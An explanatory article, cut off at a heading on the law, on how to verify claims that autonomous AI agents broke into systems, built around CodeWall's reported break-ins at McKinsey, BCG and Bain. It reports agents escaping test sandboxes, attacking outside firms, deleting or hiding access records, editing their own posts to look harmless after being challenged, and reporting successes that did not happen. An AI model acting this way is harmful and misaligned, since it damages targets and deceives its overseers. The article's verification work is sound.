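# Verifying and disclosing claims that an autonomous AI agent broke into a system

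## What does it mean to say that an AI agent hacked a system?

In 2026 several companies reported that AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers. In March CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated security testing, published *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, about how its software got into a system at the consultancy McKinsey. By early August the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed that their models had attacked outside systems during security tests. ARY News' *How Claude and Open AI models hacked companies* (2026), a Reuters summary, lists those cases.

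People use "hacked" both for finding a flaw without exploiting it and for copying a database and selling it. Anyone checking a report that an AI agent hacked a system first has to separate it into specific claims, because evidence that settles one claim often has no bearing on the others.

### The basic terms

An LLM agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", according to *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (Willison, 2025), by the programmer Simon Willison, who had collected rival definitions for years. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It takes in text and produces text, and cannot act on another computer by itself. The model writes out an action, such as a command to fetch a web page, and a surrounding program called the harness carries it out and returns the result as text. The model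 then writes its next action. The loop runs until the model reaches the goal or something stops it.

Other people include independence in the meaning of "agent". Willison quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who describes agents as "AI systems that can do work for you independently". In Altman's sense, "an agent did it" implies that nobody helped. Under Willison's definition, a system is still an agent when a person sets the goal, corrects the model every few minutes and approves each command, so how much the person did still has to be established.

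A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that someone could misuse. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, uses a similar definition from NIST, the American standards agency. An exploit is anything that makes use of the weakness, such as a program, a command or sometimes just a specially written web address. A proof of concept is an exploit whose only purpose is to show that the weakness is real. TechTarget's *proof of concept (PoC) exploit* describes it as a nonharmful attack, but warns that publishing one before the owner has fixed the flaw can give attackers a blueprint.

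A sandbox is an environment meant to keep the software running in it from reaching anything outside. Developers use sandboxes to test how well their models can hack, but the sandboxes sometimes fail to contain them. Lowenstein Sandler, a US law firm that compared the summer's disclosures, notes that Anthropic's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet, while OpenAI's models escaped theirs through a software flaw and then broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

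The target of a break-in keeps a server log, which is a list of events that a computer writes down as they happen. *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide*, a NIST draft (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023), describes each entry as a record of one observable event, such as a page request or a failed sign-in. The transcript is kept at the agent's end and holds the instructions a person typed, the model's written reasoning, the commands and their results. In one case, the owner of a server that an intruder had taken over found the intruder's files on it and passed them to OALABS, a malware research group. The files contained more than 1,000 sessions with two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. According to SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts*, they included the prompts, typos included, along with the tool calls and the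 models' reasoning.

An agent's attack should therefore appear both as text in the transcript and as traffic in the target's log. Much of the work of verifying a claim is checking whether the two records agree.

### One headline, several claims

Suppose a shop sells garden tools online and keeps a database of 40,000 customers, with their names, addresses and orders. A headline announces that an AI agent hacked it. The headline could be asserting any of the following, or all of them:

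1. The shop's system had a flaw.
2. Someone exploited the flaw.
3. Customer data became reachable (the intruder could have read it), or the intruder accessed it (did read it), exfiltrated it (copied it out of the shop's control) or altered it.
4. Someone suffered harm, meaning an actual loss as distinct from the risk of one.
5. An AI did it.
6. The AI had no human help.
7. The feat was new.

Each of these can be true while the next is false. The shop's order-tracking page has a box for an order number. The page inserts whatever a visitor types there directly into a database query, so a visitor can type database commands and have them run. This flaw is called SQL injection, after the language used to query databases. It has been on the page for two years, but nobody has exploited it, so there has been no break-in.

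An agent finds the box and types a command that requests the database's version number. The database returns the number, which means the agent has exploited the flaw. But the page signs in to the database under an account that can see only order numbers and delivery dates, so the agent can't reach the customer records. If the account could see everything, the agent could ask how many customers there are and learn that there are 40,000. It would then be able to reach all 40,000 records but would have read none of them. A firm that announced "40,000 customer records exposed" at this point would be telling the truth, but most readers would think the agent had read the records.

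An intruder can also read data without taking it. Suppose the agent runs a program on the shop's server that searches every customer record for an administrator's password, finds none, and reports only "no match". The program has read every record, but none has left the shop. This is probably rarer with agents than with human intruders, because the most capable models mostly run on their developers' machines, and any text they read has to be sent there. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement and assumes that the company hosting the model temporarily keeps a log of every input. If so, any record the model has read is already in a third company's files, whatever the operator meant to do with it.

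An intruder can copy the shop's whole customer table without changing it, or set the price of every spade to a penny without reading a single customer's name. Some changes are harmless, such as an extra full stop in the description of a discontinued rake. An intrusion can also cause harm when no data was read or changed. If the shop closes for a weekend and pays investigators, who find that no one read anything, it has still lost a weekend's sales and the investigators' fee.

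The remaining claims are about who did it and how. Suppose customers receive convincing fake invoices, and three of them pay. A security firm correctly says that its agent was in the shop's database that week, but the addresses came from a former employee with a memory stick, so no AI caused the harm. In another case, the agent did take the addresses, but a person pointed it at the order page when it got stuck and supplied a password for the last step. In a third, the agent worked alone throughout, but used a kind of flaw that testers have known about for decades.

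People who repeat such stories tend to lose these distinctions. In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform* (2026), the commentator Edward Kiledjian complained that CodeWall's post conflated what was reachable, what its agent accessed and what it exfiltrated. CodeWall had described 46.5 million chat messages as "accessible", but an article from the consultancy Milliman describes the agent as "pulling out" the same 46.5 million. Retellings can also make an incident sound less serious. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) reports that investigators "identified no evidence" of access to client data. OECD's *AI Agent Breaches McKinsey's Internal AI Platform, Exposing Sensitive Data* (2026), a database entry whose summary is labelled as AI-written, says that "no client data was compromised". That is a stronger claim, because investigators can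 fail to find evidence of access that did occur.

### Who is making the claim

Chocron and colleagues point out that, in every report of this kind, neither the organisation under attack nor the company hosting the model can link the attack to the model's activity alone. The organisation sees requests arriving from outside but cannot tell from them which model, which session or whose account was involved. The company sees the text going in and out of the model and knows whose account it is, but cannot see the outside events that prompted the text. Claimants differ in which part of the evidence they hold and in what they stand to gain from describing it.

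A firm that sells a hacking agent has the agent's transcript and whatever the target's computers sent back. It lacks the target's logs, so it cannot tell who else used the same vulnerability before it did, and it may not be able to tell live customer records from old test data. The firm also stands to gain customers from publicizing a break-in. The Decoder, an AI news site, remarked that the McKinsey break-in "clearly doubles as a calling card", and CodeWall's post ends with an invitation to prospective clients. This doesn't make the firm's claims false, but it gives the firm a reason to lead with the largest number that is true in some sense and the most dramatic lines from the transcript.

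Developers also report misuse of their models by customers. They can see the account, the prompts and the model's replies, as well as much of what the attacker's commands found, because the harness returns their output to the model. They cannot see the attacker's own machines or anything the attacker did by hand between sessions. Such a report shows that the developer is watching for misuse, but also that its model is good at breaking into systems and that its safeguards failed to stop someone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers increasingly publish reports of attackers, some linked to states, using their models. It cautions that incident reports and threat intelligence "rarely allow for confident attribution", since an apparent trend may come from AI assistance or from something unrelated.

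When an AI agent breaks into a system, the developer that ran it is best placed to make the claim, because it wrote the agent's instructions and owns the network the agent operated from. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them, according to ARY News, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. But a developer that holds the records may not review them promptly. The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report that relies on unnamed sources, says that OpenAI took about a week to realise that its agent was behind the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI said the report had inaccuracies but did not specify them. A developer that discloses its own agent's break-in also controls the timing and wording, and has an obvious interest in calling the event a configuration mistake.

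Accounts of the incident Meta disclosed show how wording can change what a model is said to have done. Meta said that its model had exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that the model had altered another company's internal environment, a further and more serious claim. Irregular, the contractor that ran the test, called the incident an issue with the evaluation environment. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that the firm would not "go into further details" when a reporter asked whether other clients had had the same problem.

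Finally, the target holds the server logs, knows which account could read which table, and can compare its data with a backup. But it has trouble telling whether a model or a person was behind the requests, because the two kinds may look the same. It also wants to reassure customers and limit its legal costs, so it has reason to confirm the flaw, emphasize how quickly it made the repair, and describe the rest in terms of what its investigators did not find.

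Lowenstein Sandler describes the record as "distributed across parties with divergent interests in how it is interpreted". A partial remedy is to give more weight to statements that go against the speaker's own interest. A target that admits a flaw is more believable on that point than the firm that found it, and a developer is likewise more believable when it admits that its agent did the damage. Even these statements may be made before the facts are established. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a review of the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, marks every factual assertion about either of them as preliminary.

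### What the evidence can and cannot settle

Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that before anyone opens a record, the claim must state what it covers, which records would settle it, who writes them and what they must show to support it. "The agent got into the customer database" is too vague to meet this standard. A claim that meets it is "Between nine and eleven on 4 May the agent's requests returned at least one row of the customer table, according to the database's own query log." Zhao allows three verdicts: supported, contradicted and undecidable. The claim is undecidable if the database's owner lost the log or never turned it on.

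Zhao also takes from auditing the difference between occurrence (the recorded event really happened) and completeness (the record contains every event that happened). One trustworthy log entry is enough to show that an intruder read customer data, but to show that nobody did, the shop needs a log that would have recorded every read, because log entries can't reveal an event that went unrecorded. How much weight "We found no evidence" deserves therefore depends on how complete the logging was.

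Checking starts with the claimant's own account, but the agent writes an account too, and researchers who build hacking tests do not take it on trust. "Agent-reported success alone is insufficient", according to *ProtoArena* (2026), which tests whether agents can exploit flaws in the way software components talk to one another. It requires evidence of the intended effect and independent corroboration, and it does not let an AI reviewer pass a case that failed the measurements. *ATOBench* (2026) tests agents whose target feeds them false evidence, and compares each final report with the recorded trace of the run. An agent can therefore report a break-in that never took place without its operator having lied. According to *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), the danger is greatest when the process that benefits from a conclusion also produces the evidence for it, a description that fits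 a seller quoting its own agent.

Screenshots add little evidence because they show only that something appeared on a screen and are easy to crop or fake. A screenshot of ten customers' names also gives the shop no information about the other 39,990. A hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from a file, is better evidence because the shop can compare it with the hash of its own copy without anyone publishing the file. Cryptographic proofs can take that idea further. Kiledjian's list of what CodeWall's post left out includes both screenshots and hashes.

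Server logs are stronger evidence because the claimant did not write them, but they record only what happened, not why. Agents can also interfere with records. Lowenstein Sandler reports that an agent at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, edited its own earlier public posts to look harmless after a human reviewer challenged its code. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites*, the forensics firm Asymmetric Security found that OpenAI agents had deleted access records or put them out of view while collecting data from 55 websites. The firm could not establish whether this was deliberate concealment or a by-product of the test's constraints. Transcripts also have limits. The Institute had only summaries of its agent's reasoning, supplied by the model's developer, and warned that these may be less faithful than the original.

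An indicator of compromise is a trace, such as an internet address or the hash of a malicious file, that other people can use to look for the same intruder. *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023) ranks these traces by how hard they are for an attacker to change. A hash is the most precise but also the most fragile, since a trivial edit to the file produces a new one. An attacker's habits and methods are the hardest to change. A match is a reason to investigate but does not prove an intrusion, because a server that attackers use may also have legitimate users. An address also does not show whether a person or a model was issuing the commands.

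Planted marker data is stronger evidence, as long as someone planted it beforehand. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) describes a set of simulated networks for testing agents, in which the checking program hides a random string in a database. An agent that can produce the string has read the database. Marker files in different folders distinguish control of an ordinary user's account from control of the whole machine. The shop could plant a record for an invented customer whose name appears nowhere else. Chocron and colleagues use markers to find out whose agent it is. The target reports the incident to an authorised body, such as a law-enforcement agency, which leaves a distinctive phrase where the agent will read it. The body then asks the model's host to search a narrow window of its logs for the phrase, and a match identifies the account running the agent. A careful attacker can have incoming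 text reworded before it reaches the model, so the researchers also tried markers that rely on meaning instead of exact words. Both uses of markers show only what happened to the marker itself, so if a stranger has the invented customer's name, that proves only that someone read one of the shop's 40,001 records.

### Claim by claim

| Claim | Evidence that would confirm it | Who holds it | How it can mislead |
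|---|---|---|---|
| The system had a flaw | A proof of concept that works for someone else; the target's confirmation | Finder, target | Confirming the flaw confirms nothing about data |
| Someone exploited it | Server log entries with the crafted request and a successful reply | Target | Logs fill up with failed attempts; intruders can delete entries |
| Data was reachable | Permissions of the account the intruder used; the claimant's account, with a count of records | Target, claimant | A count of records reads like a count of thefts |
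| The intruder accessed it | Database log of rows returned; a planted marker the claimant can quote | Target, claimant | One marker proves one record; an empty log may be an incomplete log |
| The intruder exfiltrated it | Records of outgoing traffic; hashes that match the target's files | Target, claimant | A screenshot can pass for a full copy; traffic volume does not reveal content |
| The intruder altered it | Comparison with backups and version history | Target | Staff edits can look the same; an intruder may undo a change |
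| Someone suffered harm | Losses and bills that trace back to this break-in | Target, its customers, banks | The same data may have leaked elsewhere; losses can come much later |
| An AI did it | A transcript whose times and commands match the server log; the developer's account records; indicators of compromise | Operator, developer, target | An indicator picks out a machine or a file, which a person may also have used |
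| It had no human help | The whole transcript from the first instruction, with the operator's records of work between sessions | Operator, developer | Selected quotations leave out the prompts; summaries may be unfaithful |
| The feat was new | Results of older tools on the same flaw; public records of earlier attacks | Outside researchers | The claimant usually picks the comparison |

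## What did the break-ins at McKinsey, BCG and Bain show?

In March and April 2026 CodeWall published a post on each of its agent's break-ins at McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and Bain, the three best-known management consultancies. Each consultancy acknowledged a problem and fixed it, so the flaws were real. The dispute is over how much data was involved. Nearly all of CodeWall's figures, which range from thousands of records into the trillions, count what its agent could have read. Nobody has published records that would show how much it actually read.

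Paul Price, the founder of CodeWall, the company behind these claims, said he was its only employee, according to Inshorts' *Company with 1 employee takes just 2 hours to hack McKinsey's AI*. The company has since launched formally with $4 million of funding, and SC Media UK's *CodeWall launches with $4 million to offer autonomous AI hacking agents* cites the three break-ins as demonstrations of CodeWall's product.

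### The break-in at McKinsey

McKinsey built the chatbot Lilli for its own staff and launched it in 2023. Consultants use it to search the firm's research and analyse documents. CodeWall says that it handled more than 500,000 prompts a month and that over 70% of the firm's roughly 43,000 employees used it. The agent started with a domain name and no password.

The agent found the documentation for Lilli's API, the set of addresses (endpoints) through which other programs send the chatbot requests. Anyone could read the documentation, which listed more than 200 endpoints. Most required a sign-in, but 22 did not, and one of those had an unusual SQL injection flaw. Price told The Stack, a technology news site, that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years. CodeWall tried a widely used free scanner, which also missed it. The agent noticed that the database's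 error messages repeated parts of what it had sent. It adjusted its requests fifteen times, learning from each error, until the database began to return live data. According to CodeWall, the agent's reasoning included "WOW!" when the first employee identifier appeared and "This is devastating" when the scale became clear.

CodeWall says that within two hours the agent could read and change everything in the live database that staff were using. Price said running the model cost $20. According to the post, the database held 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files, 57,000 user accounts, 384,000 AI assistants and 94,000 workspaces. The agent also found 95 configurations for AI models, 3.68 million passages from research documents, and 1.1 million files that had passed through outside AI services. It combined the injection with another flaw to read individual employees' search histories.

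All of this happened on 28 February, and by the end of that day CodeWall had documented 27 findings. It emailed McKinsey's security team a summary on 1 March. On 2 March McKinsey's security chief asked for detailed evidence, and the firm closed the open endpoints, took a development environment offline and withdrew the public documentation. CodeWall published its post on 9 March.

CodeWall describes its testing as "verification-only", meaning that the agent read only what it needed to confirm each flaw, establish its scope and document the evidence. It says it disrupted nothing, and it waited for the repair before publishing. Price also told The Stack that McKinsey's team "proof read and amended our blog post" and agreed the publication date. If so, McKinsey had a chance to object to the figures before publication, which makes it unlikely that CodeWall invented them. But Price did not say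 what McKinsey changed, and McKinsey may have cared more about removing details that would help another intruder than about correcting the count of its chat messages.

### What McKinsey confirmed

In a statement dated 11 March, McKinsey (2026) said that a security researcher had alerted it to a vulnerability in Lilli, and that it had confirmed the flaw and fixed it within hours. An investigation supported by an outside forensics firm found no evidence that this researcher or anyone else had accessed client data.

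The statement confirms the flaw, but it gives no figures and doesn't mention employees' messages, accounts or search histories, or the chatbot's instructions. It would still be true if an agent had read many messages about routine matters such as holiday rotas.

The two accounts are hard to reconcile on one point. CodeWall says its agent read individual employees' search histories, which showed what they were working on. Because consultants work for clients, some of those searches probably named a client. The agent may have read only a few searches that didn't, McKinsey may not count a consultant's search terms as client information, or its logs may not have recorded the agent reading them. The answer depends on what the investigators could see, which McKinsey has not described.

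CodeWall's claims about the files are still disputed. CodeWall counts 728,000 files, says that the file names alone were sensitive, and mentions direct download addresses for anyone who knew where to look. A source close to McKinsey told the *Financial Times* that the agent had accessed only the file names and that McKinsey stored the files themselves elsewhere, as reported in SmarterX's *An AI Agent Broke Into McKinsey's Internal Platform in Under Two Hours*. The source was anonymous and on McKinsey's side, but conceded against McKinsey's interest that the agent did read file names, which the official statement does not mention. The source's account also shows that a disputed claim remained in the post after McKinsey reviewed it.

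### Sorting the figures

Two of the well-known numbers aren't about data at all. The 22 open endpoints were possible ways in, and the two hours are a measure of speed. For the rest, what CodeWall and McKinsey have published supports this much:

| CodeWall's figure for McKinsey | Reachable | Accessed | Exfiltrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.5 million chat messages | Yes, by CodeWall's count | Unknown | Unknown |
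| 728,000 files | Names, yes; contents disputed | Names, according to the *Financial Times*' source; contents unknown | Unknown |
| 57,000 user accounts | Yes, by CodeWall's count | At least one employee identifier | Unknown beyond that identifier |
| 384,000 AI assistants, 94,000 workspaces | Yes, by CodeWall's count | Unknown | Unknown |
| 95 model configurations | Yes, by CodeWall's count | Probably some, since CodeWall describes what they contained | Unknown |
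| 3.68 million document passages | Yes, by CodeWall's count | Unknown | Unknown |
| 1.1 million files and 217,000 agent messages sent through outside AI services | Yes, by CodeWall's count | Unknown | Unknown |
| Employees' search histories (no figure) | Yes | Yes, according to CodeWall, but it does not say how many | Unknown |

The most useful outside assessment is Kiledjian's, though he writes that he took no part in the testing and has not seen McKinsey's forensic findings. He finds the attack technically sound and takes McKinsey's quick repair as support for it. He objects to the numbers because the post doesn't make clear whether the agent retrieved that many records, calculated the totals from information about the database, or did something in between. He notes that CodeWall stresses what data could be reached while McKinsey addresses what was accessed, so both could be telling the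 truth.

CodeWall's own background figures suggest that its totals are row counts. It describes the 57,000 accounts as every employee on the platform, but McKinsey has only about 43,000 employees, of whom some 30,000 use Lilli. Former staff and test accounts could make up the difference. The message total also seems high. At 500,000 prompts a month, the 32 months from Lilli's launch in July 2023 would produce 16 million prompts, or 32 million messages if each prompt received one reply. Someone who had looked through the data could have said whether staff used Lilli much more than that or the 46.5 million rows include automated messages that no consultant typed or read.

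The phrase "95 writable prompts", which appears in many retellings, combines two separate claims. CodeWall counted 95 configurations across 12 types of model. Its post separately says that the database the agent could change held Lilli's system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a chatbot how to behave. An attacker could therefore have rewritten them to make Lilli give consultants subtly bad advice. A security director quoted in The Stack combined the claims as "95 writable system prompts". CodeWall doesn't say whether each of the 95 contained a prompt or whether the agent tested its ability to change one, and nobody alleges that it altered anything. Kiledjian takes the risk to the prompts seriously but rejects CodeWall's assertion that such a change "leaves no log trail", because whether it does depends on what the target's database records.

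### How much data fits into two hours?

Kiledjian also doubts the two-hour claim, because blind SQL injection is slow. The database never displays its answer, so the attacker asks yes-or-no questions and infers each reply from how the page behaves. CodeWall hasn't published its request rate or the size of the replies, so the time estimates here use assumed values for both.

If the agent sent 100 requests a second for the full two hours, it would send 720,000 requests. It would get about 90 kilobytes of data if each reply revealed one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question, and 720 megabytes if each reply carried a kilobyte, as a long error message might.

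If the average chat message took up 500 bytes, or roughly 80 words, the full 46.5 million would come to about 23 gigabytes. The slower method, at one bit per request, would have retrieved about 180 messages in the two hours and taken 59 years to copy them all. At a kilobyte per request, the faster method would have retrieved about 1.4 million messages in the same time, or 3% of the total, and copied them all in about 65 hours.

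Counting the 46.5 million messages in Lilli takes far less data than reading them. An agent restricted to the slowest method could have obtained the count with 26 yes-or-no questions, without reading any messages, because 26 answers (26 bits) are enough to pick out any number up to about 67 million.

At these rates, the agent could not have copied all the messages in two hours. It could have done so if each reply had carried 33 kilobytes at the same pace, which would need a connection no faster than many homes have. CodeWall's phrase about live data "flowing back" suggests that the agent was getting more than one bit at a time by then. The two hours also covered only the time it took to get in. McKinsey closed the endpoints on 2 March, up to three days after the agent found the flaw, which is longer than 65 hours. The arithmetic makes it plausible that "46.5 million" is a count, as CodeWall's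 description of its testing implies, but it doesn't rule out that someone copied the messages.

Price's $20 sets a tighter limit on what the model itself read. Companies that host models charge by the token, which is about four characters of English text. Even at ten cents per million tokens, a very low price, $20 would buy 200 million tokens, or about 800 megabytes of text. That is again around 3% of the messages, so the model cannot have read most of them for that money. A program that the agent started could still have copied them without showing them to the model.

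At 60 bytes each, the 728,000 file names come to 44 megabytes. Copying them would take more than a month at one bit per request, but about seven minutes at a kilobyte per request.

### How "accessible" became "extracted"

CodeWall caused some of the confusion. Its post describes the messages as accessible, but the one-line summary on its home page reads, "What it extracted was worse than we expected." A reader who saw only that line would assume the agent had taken the data.

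SmarterX went further, writing that the agent "extracted 46.5 million unencrypted, plaintext chat messages", though two sentences later it relayed the *Financial Times*' point about file names. It also changed McKinsey's denial. McKinsey had denied only that client data was accessed, and its denial included access by CodeWall. SmarterX reported that the investigation found no unauthorised access of any kind by anyone other than CodeWall. It also credited the *Financial Times* with describing the firm's "intellectual crown jewels", a phrase from CodeWall's post, which made a seller's description look like a newspaper's.

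The word "accessed" was a more common exaggeration. FStech's *McKinsey working to fix flaws in AI system after hack*, which summarises the *Financial Times*, reports that hackers "accessed millions of internal messages" but says they reached only the names of the documents. OECD's database entry likewise describes access to 46.5 million messages and 728,000 file names. Both probably described the files correctly because someone close to McKinsey had publicly disputed the claim about the files. Nobody had publicly disputed the claim about the messages, so it was repeated.

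A few publications avoided the problem. The headline *McKinsey AI chatbot hacked to potentially access thousands of files* is accurate because it includes the word "potentially". The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms caused by AI systems, filed the McKinsey case as an incident because CodeWall alleged real access to a live system and not just a theoretical weakness. That decision is sound whatever the true number of messages, because access to a single employee identifier is enough to count as an incident.

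### BCG

On 12 March, three days after the McKinsey post, CodeWall's agent began examining BCG. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked BCG's Data Warehouse*, the agent found public documentation listing 372 endpoints for a BCG data platform. One endpoint ran any database query a visitor sent and returned the result, without requiring a sign-in.

That endpoint connected to a data warehouse, a large database for analysis, with 3.17 trillion rows (131.2 terabytes). Much of it was information about people's careers that BCG had licensed from other companies, including 553 million job histories with pay and seniority and 12.8 billion records of employees' skills. It also held 3 billion purchase receipts. CodeWall itemises about 236 billion rows, or 7% of the total, and does not say what the rest contained. It also reports finding BCG's own data, including the real names of staff, their sign-in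 times, and a list matching 399 employees to the client cases they were working on. The account the agent used could change data as well as read it.

CodeWall notified BCG on the day it found the flaw. On 14 March BCG replied, received the full evidence and fixed the flaw. CodeWall published its post on 31 March. CodeWall says it shared several drafts with BCG over a week and incorporated BCG's feedback, and that BCG declined to comment for the post.

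According to *Bain & Company and Boston Consulting Group* (2026), a summary of a *Financial Times* report by the security-ratings firm Rankiteo, BCG said it had fixed the problem within hours and that the flaw affected only an isolated data warehouse holding anonymised, public data. The timing fits CodeWall's, since BCG made the repair on the day it received the evidence. BCG's description of the data is harder to reconcile with CodeWall's. Job histories could be both "licensed" and "public" if a vendor compiled them from public web pages and then sold them, but names and sign-in times are neither anonymous nor public. CodeWall has not published even a redacted sample of them, and the evidence it sent to BCG remains private. BCG's *Responsible Disclosure Program Terms of Use* exclude third parties' data, so the source of the data also bears on whether BCG had authorised the test.

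For BCG, unlike McKinsey, the transfer time nearly rules out a full copy. The endpoint returned results directly, so the agent was not limited to extracting a bit at a time. But at one gigabit per second, 131.2 terabytes would take twelve days to transfer, and BCG closed the endpoint at most three days after the agent found it. Copying everything in that time would have required an uninterrupted connection more than four times as fast and enough storage for the data.

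### Bain

The break-in at Bain took the least skill. CodeWall's *How We Hacked Bain's Competitive Intelligence Platform* is about Pyxis, a service that analyses consumer spending for Bain and its clients. The code that the Pyxis website sent to every visitor's browser contained a working username and password. The agent found them within 18 minutes and signed in, then used a SQL injection flaw to reach 11 databases.

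CodeWall reports finding 159 billion rows of consumer transactions, from which the suppliers had removed people's names, and 9,989 conversations with the platform's AI. It also found 36,869 tokens, which let their holder use a service without signing in again. Each was stored beside an employee's email address and was valid for a year. Another endpoint would have let an intruder create accounts and alter the staff directory that controls sign-ins, so changing the leaked password would not have been enough to shut them out.

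This post contains better evidence of access than the other two. It includes a screenshot of the Pyxis dashboard taken during the test and quotes three questions that clients' employees had typed, with the company names blacked out. One asked about market share in the pizza and Italian category. CodeWall could not have quoted these questions unless it or its agent had read them, and publishing them showed that they had left Bain's control. They are the clearest published example of exfiltrated data in the three cases, though they are only three sentences from nearly ten thousand conversations.

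| CodeWall's figure | Reachable | Accessed | Exfiltrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCG: 3.17 trillion rows | Yes, by CodeWall's count | Unknown | Almost certainly not in full |
| BCG: 399 employees matched to client cases | Yes, by CodeWall's count | Unknown | Unknown |
| Bain: 159 billion transaction rows | Yes, by CodeWall's count | Unknown | Unknown |
| Bain: 9,989 conversations | Yes, by CodeWall's count | At least three | Three quoted questions |
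| Bain: 36,869 sign-in tokens | Yes, by CodeWall's count | Unknown | Unknown |

CodeWall took longer to tell Bain than it had taken to tell McKinsey or BCG. Its agent found the flaws on 12 March, but CodeWall did not write to Bain until 17 March. Bain replaced the password the next day and finished its repairs on 19 March. The post appeared on 13 April. CodeWall says Bain responded quickly and professionally, but does not mention any review of drafts.

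Bain said it had resolved the issue quickly with outside help. It also said that Pyxis runs separately from its main client systems and stores no proprietary data, and it disputed CodeWall's account of the scope, according to Rankiteo. AI Directory's *Hacker says it accessed Bain Pyxis AI tool using public code*, which also draws on the *Financial Times*, adds that Bain disagreed with how CodeWall described the platform. Neither summary gives a competing figure. Bain's description of the data may be accurate, since the transactions came from an outside supplier. But the conversations did not, and a food company's questions about a rival reveal something about its plans even if they don't count as "proprietary data". The claim about the staff directory matters more. CodeWall says the endpoint would have let an intruder add accounts to the directory that Bain uses for sign-ins. If so, Pyxis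 was less separate than Bain suggests. CodeWall doesn't say whether the agent tried this.

### Who chose the targets?

CodeWall wrote that its agent "autonomously suggested" McKinsey as a target, citing the firm's public disclosure policy and recent updates to Lilli. CodeWall also predicts that agents which select and attack their own targets "will become the new normal". Kiledjian took CodeWall's account at face value and called it a worrying thing to advertise.

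Price gave The Stack a more modest account. He said he had prompted a model to identify high-profile organisations with public disclosure guidelines, along with "a few other parameters". So Price decided what kind of organisation to look for, and the model found ones that matched, of which McKinsey is an unsurprising example. The agent gave McKinsey's disclosure policy as one reason for choosing it, but Price had already made having such a policy a condition. Even in the original post, CodeWall wrote "we decided to point our autonomous offensive agent at it", which suggests that the company made the final decision itself.

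How much the model contributed depends on the wording of the prompt. If Price asked for large firms that had recently updated an internal AI tool, the prompt itself nearly identified the target. Fanatical Futurist's *McKinsey's internal AI gets hacked by researchers using new AI pentest tools* (2026) repeats an interview with The Register in which Price declined to share the exact prompts his team had used against the chatbot. In the same interview, he called the whole process, including research on the target, "fully autonomous".

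The later posts describe more of what people did. Before the BCG break-in, CodeWall gave its agent data on the response to the McKinsey post and asked who was likely to have the same problems. The agent named BCG, and CodeWall writes that it "agreed with the assessment" and set the agent to work. With Bain, people had the idea first. CodeWall had a theory that the third big consultancy would have similar flaws, and writes that "our agent agreed". CodeWall also says that the agent learns from every engagement, and so knew what to look for by the time it reached Bain. But by CodeWall's own timelines, the agent began work on BCG and Bain on the same day, so it had at most a few hours' experience of BCG to draw on.

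## When does access amount to harm?

Most of CodeWall's figures count what its agent could have read at the three consultancies. Security researchers usually report flaws this way, because they work before any loss has occurred and are not supposed to cause one. A tester who stops after one row of a database knows only that the other rows could have been read too. The owner also needs to know the worst case to decide how urgently to fix the flaw.

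A court hearing a compensation claim asks what the claimant lost. A regulator has to decide whether anyone needs a warning. The people whose records were in the database want to know whether to change a password or watch a bank account, which they can't tell from a statement that an intruder could have read 40,000 records.

### Severity scores and records of use

Security teams commonly rate flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), owned by FIRST, a non-profit that supports incident-response teams. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) warns that the base score, the one most often published, measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk. The base score depends on properties of the flaw itself, such as whether an attacker needs a password. If two shops run the same faulty page, the flaw gets the same base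 score in both, even if one shop's database holds records of 40,000 customers and the other's is an empty test copy.

The scale is based on expert opinion, not records of losses. FIRST sorted about 15 million possible combinations of ratings into 270 groups, asked experts which groups were worse, and ranked them with the method used to rank chess players. A score of 9 therefore means that experts considered that kind of flaw worse than the kind that scores 7. The calculation also assumes the worst about attackers by default, so better information about them can only lower the score, and news of a real break-in doesn't raise it.

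The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a list of flaws that attackers have used, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for an entry. The flaw must have an identifier in the public CVE list and a clear remedy, and there must be reliable evidence that someone ran malicious code on a system without the owner's permission. CISA does not consider how easy the flaw would be to exploit.

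Even this catalogue does not record harm. CISA counts failed attempts, including attacks on a honeypot (a decoy system set up to attract intruders), but not scanning, security research or proofs of concept. A criminal's fruitless attack on a decoy would therefore count as evidence for an entry, but the attack in which CodeWall's agent got live data out of McKinsey's database probably would not, because CodeWall was doing research. The criteria depend partly on the actor's intent, so they are hard to apply to an agent that attacks an outside system during its developer's own test. The catalogue would also miss most flaws like Lilli's, because CVE identifiers mainly go to products that many organisations use, not to software a company builds for itself.

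In June 2026 CISA changed how US federal agencies must use this information. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* explains that agencies now weigh whether a system is publicly reachable, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attacker could automate the exploit, and whether success would give partial or total control. They no longer have to set priorities by CVSS score. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, an agency has three days to fix a catalogued flaw on a public system if attackers can automate the exploit or gain total control, and 14 or 60 days in less urgent cases. In some cases, CISA also requires the agency to check whether an intruder got in before the repair, because fixing the flaw doesn't remove someone who is already inside.

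### How the law draws the line

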